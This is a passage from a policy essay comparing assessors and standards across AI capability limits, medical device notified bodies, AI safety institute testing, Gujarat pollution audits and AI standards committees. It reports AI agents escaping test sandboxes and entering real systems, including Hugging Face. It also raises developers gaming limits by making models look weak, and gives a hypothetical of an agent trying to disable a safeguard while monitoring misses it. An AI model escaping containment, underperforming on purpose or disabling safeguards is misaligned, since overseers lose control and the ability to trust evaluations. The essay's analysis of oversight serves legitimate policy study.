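Comparing companies is difficult, however. The forum user Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprise of 20 on the logarithmic scale. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their log-perplexities, the average surprise per token, are 1.0 and 0.8. This difference comes entirely from how the models split the text, yet it is about as large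 as OpenAI's reported progress since GPT-3.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this part of the problem.

For the test text, OpenAI used a small sample of its own unpublished code, which keeps the answers out of the training data but prevents anyone else from repeating the measurement.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity describes a model only as it stands after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions, to teach it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published figures with a capability score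 that combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o1 and o3, which were more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss shows roughly the minimum a model can do, whereas a safety limit depends on the maximum.

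The measure is also easy to game. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a limit would give companies a reason to make their models look weak. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a developer near the limit could pretrain a weaker model and make up the difference with more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. The developer could also choose a test text that its model happens to predict badly.

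Kaplan's objection is convincing against a limit based on perplexity alone. But Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so the two disagree less than it may seem. Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan would also have outside auditors work inside the companies to check the figures.

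The capability score has some of the same faults as perplexity. Anthropic calculates it mostly from internal benchmarks, using its own version of an Epoch AI index, and the results are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. So each company has proposed a measure that, in its present form, only that company can calculate. By contrast, several laboratories can apply the smartcard industry's published points table to the same card.

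Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. According to The Rundown AI, Pachocki had wanted in September for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Until that happens, a limit would bind only the companies that accept it.

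### Tests that reached real systems

Developers can rely on these measurements only if the model stays inside the test environment. Evaluators test whether a model can attack computer systems by giving it imitation targets in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox. In 2026 this isolation failed at four leading developers.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its development, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. According to the company, it also temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped a training sandbox.

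Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

These cases are good evidence that a practice can be common among the leading companies and still be inadequate. Companies that learn from one another's safety frameworks can easily leave out the same thing. All four companies had published frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators for years. But the frameworks deal mainly with which capabilities to test for and how to protect the finished model. The common elements METR found include securing the model against theft and safeguards for its release, but there is no separate heading for containing the test itself.

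Whether the companies' isolation methods were state of the art depends on which definition applies. Under the medical definition, they might have qualified because the field generally accepted them. The official guide to the machinery directive instead defines the state of the art as the most effective means available at a reasonable cost. The companies would have had more difficulty meeting that definition, because a test network with no route to the internet is neither new nor especially expensive. They could reply that some realistic tests need outside software or services, but that would justify only a narrow, monitored connection.

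The disclosures don't show how often isolation fails, because the companies run many tests and nobody has published the total. But they do show that informal practice can respond quickly. OpenAI paused parts of its development soon after the Hugging Face break-in, faster than any committee could have changed a standard.

The failures also cast doubt on test results. If an agent gets outside the test environment, it may find tools or answers that the evaluators did not plan for, and its score no longer measures what they intended. A developer that relies on such results may choose the wrong safeguards even if it follows every step of its published safety framework.

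## Do different assessors reach the same verdict?

The simplest way to check an assessor is to give the same case to another assessor. Researchers and journalists have done this with medical devices, and government institutes have done it with AI models. The assessors disagreed each time, sometimes because one had made a mistake and sometimes because the rules did not determine the answer.

### Eight reviewers and one gas pump

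Oltmanns, D'Agosto and Spitzenberger (2025), in *"Appropriateness" of Clinical Data Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, asked notified bodies what evidence a manufacturer would need before selling a hypothetical new model of laparoscopic insufflator. This device pumps carbon dioxide into a patient's abdomen to give surgeons room to work during keyhole surgery. Surgeons have used such pumps for decades, and EU law classes them as medium-risk.

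The Medical Device Regulation requires "sufficient" clinical evidence but doesn't define how much that is. It counts only data from the device itself or from one that is demonstrably equivalent. A new insufflator hasn't been used on patients yet, so its maker can pay for a clinical study or look for an equivalent device. The maker can also use an exception that allows bench tests and other non-clinical data where clinical data are not appropriate. Decades of experience with other insufflators count only as background on the state of the art.

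The researchers wrote a plan that relied on the exception. It covered the pump's risks, the known safety of insufflators in general, the laboratory tests, and a survey to collect data on patients after launch. They sent it to reviewers at eight notified bodies in four member states, and one interviewer then discussed it with each of them.

| Reviewer's view of the evidence needed before sale | Reviewers |
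|---|---|
| Non-clinical data are enough | 2 |
| Clinical data are preferable, but non-clinical data alone might do in some circumstances | 2 |
| Clinical data are necessary, but could come from other devices of the same type | 1 |
| Data from an equivalent device are clearly preferable | 1 |
| Clinical data are strongly needed, though an equivalent device's might do in some circumstances | 2 |

None of the eight reviewers insisted on a new clinical study. Two would have accepted non-clinical data, but three could not be persuaded to apply the exception to this pump. A manufacturer that approached two of the eight at random would have had about a one-in-five chance of getting one from each of these two groups.

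The reviewers also disagreed on smaller points. Official guidance lists the features of "well-established technology". Half of the reviewers thought the pump had them, while the others objected to its lack of a market history, its complex design or both. The reviewers who accepted the exception all wanted the manufacturer to collect clinical data after launch, but another reviewer gave the need for such data as a reason to refuse the exception.

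The interviewer then asked the reviewers to ignore the regulation and answer from their experience as physicians, vets or biologists. Six now considered non-clinical data sufficient. A seventh wanted data from an equivalent device but would have treated any device of the same type as equivalent, and the eighth wanted data from the pump itself. In their discussion, the researchers count seven of the eight as accepting non-clinical data, apparently including the seventh reviewer. The reviewers agreed much more about what evidence the pump needed medically than about what the law required.

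Oltmanns and colleagues conclude that the answer is "dependent on the notified body or even the specific reviewer". Their study is good evidence that reviewers lack a common view, but not of how common the disagreement is. Two of the eight reviewers (25%) would readily accept non-clinical data, but even if the eight were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between 3% and 65%. The researchers had planned to ask every notified body designated under the regulation, but stopped after eight because the answers already diverged. They might have continued if the first eight had agreed.

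The interviewer usually represents manufacturers, as the researchers acknowledge, and may have nudged reviewers towards asking for less. Only one reviewer from each body took part, so the answers may reflect that employee's opinion rather than the body's policy. None of the reviewers had to sign a certificate. With a real file, a hesitant reviewer could have asked for more tests and perhaps been satisfied.

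An earlier set of interviews supports the part about individual reviewers. For *Navigating Medical Device Certification* (2022), Baines, Hoogendoorn and colleagues interviewed 22 people, including three from notified bodies, mostly about software. Many, including notified body staff, reported significant variation both between notified bodies and within them. One consultant said that "you can't argue with an auditor". These are impressions from people recruited largely through the researchers' own networks, and the researchers did not compare two verdicts on the same product. Still, notified body staff have little to gain from calling their colleagues inconsistent.

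If reviewers differ this much over a familiar pump, they probably differ at least as much over AI. The notified bodies' questionnaire for medical AI sets no minimum figures, so each reviewer has to decide which answers are good enough.

### Why manufacturers can't look up earlier decisions

The insufflator's manufacturer can't look up how notified bodies have decided past cases, the way a lawyer can look up how courts have applied a vague statute. BioMed Alliance's *Review of the EU medical device regulations* (2025), written on behalf of 35 European medical societies, explains why. Notified bodies owe their clients confidentiality. They are independent companies, so the EU law on public access to documents, which covers the European Medicines Agency, does not apply to them. No public database shows what evidence they accepted for similar devices.

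The regulations prohibit notified bodies from advising a manufacturer before it submits its file, so the manufacturer cannot ask them in advance what they will accept. The regulations now allow an early "structured dialogue", but the BioMed Alliance found it unclear how this differs from the prohibited advice. Notified bodies reported that they ask for more information two or three times during an average assessment of a high-risk device. Some of those requests surely arise because manufacturers have to guess what the notified body will accept.

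A large EU-funded research project reached a similar view. Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices*, argue that the ban on advice makes decisions more variable and harder to predict. The project also found that published studies are a poor substitute for the confidential reports. None of the 30 orthopaedic implants it reviewed had a published randomised trial when it was approved.

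Researchers who ask the notified bodies directly also get little information. For the same project, *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* asked 40 of them how many certificates they had issued, refused or restricted for high-risk implants, and 13 replied.

This secrecy protects the trade secrets in a technical file. Notified bodies are also barred from giving advice, because a body that helps design a study may find it hard to reject the result. Two of the notified bodies that Baines and colleagues interviewed wanted to keep this ban, partly to protect their independence. But under the medical definition, the state of the art is what the field generally accepts. If the decisions that show what assessors accept are confidential, a manufacturer can comply with the rest of the law and still not know what the state of the art is.

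Smartcard laboratories also keep their sample ratings confidential, so outsiders can't easily check how often two laboratories would rate the same attack differently. But if two laboratories disagree, they can use the public points table to find the factor they scored differently. The insufflator's reviewers had no such table, so a manufacturer who got a different second opinion wouldn't learn why it differed.

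### Three institutes test one model

AI evaluators have been more open about their disagreements. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government institutes each tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, in a pilot exercise for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results for two public benchmarks. One consists of school maths problems. The other tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer.

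| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Maths, after the institutes compared their code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In maths, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore still recorded more than two and a half times as many wrong answers as the US. The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. The gap came from how the institutes extracted the final answer from the model's text, and from limits on how much the model could write. A model that solves a problem but runs out of space before stating the answer appears unable to do the maths. Once Singapore corrected its result, the largest gap shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.6.

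The gap in reading comprehension had a different cause. The British institute gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and Singapore added four examples. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions to raise the score. Its result was 9.4 points higher than the British one, though no one had made a mistake. The British figure is roughly what an ordinary user would get, while the American one is closer to what the model can do.

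If a safety framework had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered them. The network chose two easy benchmarks for this trial run, and neither measures a dangerous ability. But developers also choose prompts and length limits when they test for dangerous abilities, and few let two outsiders compare logs.

The network's second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks.

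These later exercises involved more countries but fewer independent tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, worked out what each institute did. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform, and the other institutes mainly translated and judged the answers. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. In the third, Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, but Singapore ran them. When institutes share one platform and one scoring guide, their agreement is weak evidence that they would have agreed on their own. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise by the network.

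### What changes an agent's score

The third exercise better shows which choices matter. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. In the cybersecurity tests, the British, Australian and EU institutes asked two open models, "E" and "F", to look for hidden codes in imitation computer systems. The institutes changed one setting at a time and gave the models ten attempts at each task. In the other tests, agents received tasks in nine languages that involved fraud or sensitive data, and both people and AI models judged how the agents behaved.

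| What the evaluators varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prompt | With added reasoning instructions, Model E's success on the easier task set fell from 67.5% to 62.0%. Across all the tests, prompts had no statistically significant effect. |
| Tools | Removing a tool had no statistically significant effect either. The models found workarounds, but without the Python tool, Model F used 120 times as much text on the easier set. |
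| Number of attempts | On the easier set, Model E solved 49% of tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. For Model F the figure was 57%. |
| Scoring | AI judges and human annotators disagreed about whether the agent had behaved safely in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. |

The number of attempts can change the headline figure a lot. One evaluator might count a task as solved if the model manages it at least once in ten attempts, and another only if it succeeds every time. For Model F, the two scores would differ by 57 percentage points. An evaluator worried about hackers should prefer the first count, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, while a company that wants a reliable assistant should prefer the second.

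Scoring matters almost as much. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question, the annotators marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished. The annotators also sometimes reached different conclusions about the same record, and they disagreed about the tasks themselves, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

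The results for prompts and tools are evidence that not every small choice matters. Doubling the amount of text a model could use also made almost no difference. But both models were fairly weak, and the evaluators tried only two changes of prompt. The gap was much larger in the pilot exercise, which used a different model and more heavily tailored instructions.

One other setting did matter. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, cut Model E's average score on the easier tasks by 39% between the lowest and highest values. Model F barely reacted. (The report's closing recommendations swap the two models, so a reader who skips to the end will adjust the wrong one.)

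### Mistakes, vague rules and honest disagreement

Assessors can disagree because one is less skilled or less careful, because the criteria are vague, or because well-informed people judge the same evidence differently. Distinguishing these causes matters because neither training assessors nor clarifying the criteria will fix all of them.

Disagreement caused by a lack of skill or care is the easiest to recognise, because it usually disappears when assessors look at each other's work. Singapore's first maths score is the clearest example. In the agent tests, the instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. An institute that missed the error would have reported the model as weaker than it was.

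In medical devices, an assessor's skill is harder to judge from outside. The BioMed Alliance notes that no public list shows which notified bodies have special expertise in rare products, such as a fully implantable artificial heart or a diagnostic system built on a deep neural network. In an online survey by Oltmanns and colleagues, five of the eleven notified body respondents dropped out before the detailed questions on non-clinical data, compared with about a quarter of the manufacturers and consultants. Some of the notified body respondents may have been busy, but the researchers also got the impression from the interviews that some reviewers did not examine such data closely.

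Vague criteria probably explain more of the disagreement about the insufflator than gaps in medical knowledge or very different attitudes to risk, because the reviewers moved closer together when they could ignore the regulation. The number of texts they have to consider probably makes agreement harder. In a personal talk titled *Nothing is binding. Everything is required*, Nistor (2022), a physician at the Austrian company QMD Services, counted the documents relevant to an artificial hip joint. There were 37 official guidance documents and between 45 and 70 ordinary standards, but no harmonised standard or common specification. Two conscientious reviewers could rely on different documents and both defend their choice.

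The remaining disagreement is honest. One of the eight reviewers still wanted data from the pump itself after setting the law aside, which is a respectable view about how much uncertainty patients should bear. The question about sending data to a doctor is similar. Settling it in advance in an evaluation guide would make the annotators agree more often, but some would be following an instruction they thought was wrong.

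### Is some disagreement useful?

When nobody knows the right test, requiring every assessor to use the same one could spread a mistake. If all three institutes had used the British instructions for the reading test, they would have agreed more closely, but all of them would have underestimated the model. Underestimating a dangerous ability is the more serious error. Using different methods can also reveal a fault that a shared program or scoring guide would hide.

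Assessors can agree on a bad verdict. Before the current medical device regulation existed, two British publications, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *BMJ*, set up a fictitious company and sought approval for a metal-on-metal artificial hip modelled on one of the worst failures in orthopaedics. According to EPHA, a European public health alliance, they visited 14 notified bodies, and only four raised concerns about the implant. The other ten were consistent with one another, so a measure of agreement alone would have counted the four careful ones as outliers. These were visits from a supposed client rather than full assessments, so some of the ten might have found the problem later.

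This is a good argument for letting assessors use different methods. It is a weaker argument for letting them apply different pass marks to the same evidence. If one notified body accepts bench tests for the insufflator and another demands patient data, the first body's certificate is valid across the Union, and patients everywhere get the device on the more lenient terms. (A company that knows which body is which can also take advantage of it.)

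Evaluators also need to see the differences between assessors before they can learn from them. The three institutes tested the same model, recorded their settings and published the scores side by side, so other evaluators can see how a prompt or a length limit affects the results. Singapore and South Korea later took a similar approach in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They brought together the scenarios, agent software and scoring criteria each had developed, and tested how agents handle sensitive information in 12 routine tasks.

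A manufacturer normally takes its medical device to one notified body, which gives its reasons in a confidential report, so reviewers at different bodies rarely hear one another's arguments. The two reviewers who would have accepted the insufflator on non-clinical data and the three who refused might all have had good arguments, but they would never have compared them in an ordinary assessment.

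## Do assessors and committees serve those who pay for them?

A manufacturer has an incentive to hire the notified body that demands the least evidence. Notified bodies know this, and one with a reputation for strictness may lose customers. This is a form of capture, the shaping of a rule or judgment to suit those it is meant to bind.

Capture can happen without payment. An assessor may depend on the company for information and see only what the company chooses to show. People who have worked for the same firms may also share a view of what is reasonable, without anyone paying for it or hiding anything. Each kind of capture needs a different remedy. Changing who pays the assessor would not reveal a material that the company hides during inspections, and surprise inspections would not help with a committee whose members all think alike.

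The evidence is much better on payment than on the other two, and the best of it comes from textile factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures their emissions on three visits. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, but a team may audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

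Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. At the lower price, an auditor could not have taken all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for two years.

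| | Existing rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings match the colleges' |

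Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the existing rules, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements in both groups.

For dust and soot particles, auditors working under the existing rules reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Auditors who made up a reading apparently chose one that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

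The new rules cut this figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had used such penalties on about a tenth of the plants, cutting off their water or electricity.

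Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

### Which change made the difference?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy had its own effect in the second year. For the other changes, they explain why each probably depends on the rest. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and still take a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks a sample of the readings. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

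The improvement in the experiment did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (15 of 34 in the second year), and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules.

This result is also evidence about shared outlook. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, firms that slanted their reports for one client were fairly honest about another in the same season. But random assignment also gave them clients they had no ties to, so Bazerman could still be right about long relationships.

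The evidence from Gujarat is therefore weak support for changing only who picks the assessor. Under the AI Act's new procedure for some biometric systems, the Commission seems to choose the notified body, but the provider still pays it. This arrangement resembles only the first of the four changes.

The method would also transfer imperfectly to notified bodies. A second team can measure the smoke from the same chimney again, and a large gap between the readings is hard to explain innocently. But a notified body mostly judges documents, and the eight reviewers of the gas pump disagreed about the same plan without any dishonesty. A back-check would find many such differences, and it would be hard to tell which ones the fee had caused.

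But payment probably matters outside India as well. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### A hip implant that didn't exist

Nobody has run such an experiment on notified bodies. The closest equivalent came in 2012, when reporters from the *Daily Telegraph* and the *BMJ* presented them with a fake hip implant. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012), the *BMJ*'s article on the system, asked whether these organisations were fit for purpose.

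The health alliance EPHA counted ten of 14 notified bodies that raised no concerns, but other accounts seem to conflict with this. *Telegraph article concerning potentially dangerous medical implants*, the reply from the notified bodies' association Team-NB, refers to only three bodies whose practices the newspaper had questioned. Hungary's health authority investigated the country's notified bodies and found no wrongdoing.

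The *Telegraph* reported that certain notified bodies in eastern and south-eastern Europe were willing to certify potentially dangerous products. That is a more serious charge than keeping quiet about a risk in a first meeting, which a body can do without promising anything. Being willing to certify a product is still different from certifying it. Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources said the Hungarian bodies knew about the implant's risks and gave the reporters information as the law allows. According to the ministry, they made no offer and signed no contract because they had too little data about the device.

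The Hungarian reply is a good answer to the claim that these bodies sold certificates, but a weaker one to the claim that they sounded willing to sell them, because an investigation of contracts and offers would not establish what somebody said in a meeting. A national authority also has some interest in clearing the bodies in its own country.

Team-NB did not dispute the reporters' account in detail. It defended the system as a whole but said its implementation needed improvement. It also noted that the number of notified bodies had almost doubled since the system began. Its members agreed to make their voluntary code of conduct compulsory. The Commission had already proposed the new medical device law a month earlier, so the investigation did not prompt it.

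The reporters also showed that shopping for an assessor can be cheap. After 14 meetings, a real manufacturer with a bad product would have known which four bodies to avoid, without paying for an assessment.

### What nobody checked at PIP

The PIP scandal was mainly a failure of information. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, had approval for breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone. It filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone instead, and several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants. In 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, the French regulator inspected the factory and discovered the fraud.

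The company's notified body was TÜV Rheinland. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 *Schmitt* judgment, TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. During that period it never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors.

Inspectors can detect this kind of fraud by comparing a company's purchase and sales records. A company that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of silicone. If its invoices show that it bought only 10 tonnes of the approved material, the other 20 must have come from somewhere else. An inspector who only reads the quality manual and tours a factory that has prepared for the visit will not notice the shortfall.

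TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too, and the courts spent years considering whether it should have done more. Money may have been part of the reason it missed the fraud, because an assessor has little commercial reason to order tests that the rules don't require and the client doesn't want. But a publicly funded inspector could have missed the fraud just as easily by announcing every visit and not examining the company's records.

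Audits in Gujarat had the same weakness. Under both sets of rules, auditors scheduled their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day. The colleges' visits were a better check partly because they were unannounced.

### Who writes the AI standards?

Companies pay their own employees to take part in standards committees rather than paying the committees for a verdict, so the companies that can spare the most people have an advantage.

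CEN and CENELEC don't publish the membership of JTC 21, the committee that writes the European AI standards. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, therefore searched LinkedIn and other online sources. It found 143 people who described themselves, or whom others described, as members.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
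|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, usually one per firm. The big American and Chinese companies had more people each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee. The search also found former staff of these companies who now worked elsewhere, including six who had spent many years at IBM.

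The list is incomplete. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials put the membership at more than 200 but agreed that industry had the majority. They called this "a functional feature of standards", which are highly technical and need input from companies.

A year later, however, the European Commission told the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. The detailed results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people replied.

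The two counts may differ mainly because of the consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with the companies to reach its headline figure of 55%. If the questionnaire counted many of them as independents, the companies could lose their majority even with the same membership. Reclassifying all 24 consultants in the first count would reduce the companies' share to 38%. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they work for, so outsiders can't tell which count is fairer.

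Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. National standards bodies vote on European drafts, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make very similar points, then later learning that they all had the same line manager. The EU funds four organisations to speak for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote.

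Much of this comes from anonymous critics of the process, so it deserves some caution. But JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said on the record that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups mobilise everything they can. He also said that many participants prefer standards based on best practice over enforceable requirements.

Having a text ready may matter more than having many members. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and the closer the final standard stays to it, the less the company has to change. The questionnaire for medical AI similarly developed from a text that a consultancy, a notified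 body and an AI company had helped write.

### What happened to the companies' preferred standard

A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, was also the quality management editor for JTC 21, the European committee. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, big American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the standard. Other members objected that it deals with how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products.

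The companies did not get what they wanted. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and depart from the text where it did not fit. The European Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, and Europe got its own standard, EN 18286.

But the argument held up the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the big companies wanted the delay because they would rather settle such matters at the international level, where fewer critics take part, though nobody has shown this. In this case, a few companies could choose the starting point and slow the committee down, but not dictate the result.

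The European Commission defends the companies' role on the grounds that turning a legal requirement into a specification takes people who have built such systems, and that companies are the main users of the finished standard. This argument is correct but incomplete. An academic who has never deployed hiring software may not know which tests are practical or how customers misuse the product. Smartcards also show that an industry-led group can write a demanding test.

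Smartcards had an advantage that much of AI lacks, however, because the banks and other card issuers that helped write the test lose money when a card fails. A job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects is not the software company's customer and probably never learns what happened. Companies' expertise is a good reason to have them on the committee, but that leaves open who will represent the applicant.

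### The ombudswoman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The organisation wanted the Commission to hold the standards bodies to rules like those for its own expert groups. Under those rules, committees would have to publish their members' affiliations, minutes and working documents, and consultants would have to name their clients.

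The European Commission objected that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. This is a strong argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against requiring members to disclose them, since a member can name their employer and keep their seat.

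The EU's highest court has ruled that the public has a right to see harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission opposed disclosing drafts and minutes, arguing that they are not yet part of that law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished documents. European Ombudsman Anjinho replied in an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the court had left open the question of minutes and participant lists.

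Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the inquiry found no maladministration, and the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before it approves them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of non-binding suggestions, which the Ombudsman announced two days later.

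The finding about substantive review has some support. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission has also kept this work in-house. For earlier standards it had used the consultancy EY, which has members on JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry.

But officials who review a draft see only the text the committee submits. They can notice that it is vague, but they are less likely to notice that the committee discussed and dropped a stricter test, which minutes would show. Yeung and Shaw want to go further and have the Commission itself preside over politically disputed digital standards, in the form of common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players,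 experts warn*.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of frontier AI models depend on developers even more than a notified body depends on a manufacturer. A manufacturer that needs a certificate must show its file to some notified body, whereas an AI developer can often decide whether a particular evaluator sees anything beyond the public product. In late 2026, two leading developers published new terms.

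Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six employees of METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measure, access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners that banking regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

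OpenAI gave access to more assessors. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope of work. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms look better for METR, and OpenAI's may be better for the field as a whole, since four organisations are less likely to all overlook the same thing. But if a developer helps set the scope of an assessment, the assessor may examine the wrong things, even if its report is honest.

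The effect of redactions depends on what the company removes. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring missed 30 of 100 staged attempts by an AI agent to disable a safeguard. Readers would still learn that the monitoring often fails if the company removed the description of the successful method, but they would learn very little if it removed the figure. A company could describe either as confidential. Delay can do similar damage, because a warning about a model is much less useful after a million people have started using it. OpenAI can request a delay but not require one, but an assessor who hopes for another agreement next year may find it hard to refuse.

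For AI evaluators, dependence on developers for access may be a bigger problem than payment. As of 2025, METR said it had accepted no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had given it free access to models and computing credits. No figure is readily available for what, if anything, evaluators receive under the new agreements. But even an unpaid evaluator needs access to have something to publish, so a developer can reward or punish it without spending money.

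Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is therefore only partly right. METR's staff may see about as much as an examiner would, but a bank examiner works for a public authority, and the bank can't choose a different one. Anthropic and OpenAI can still choose their assessors, as the factories in Gujarat could before the researchers assigned their auditors.

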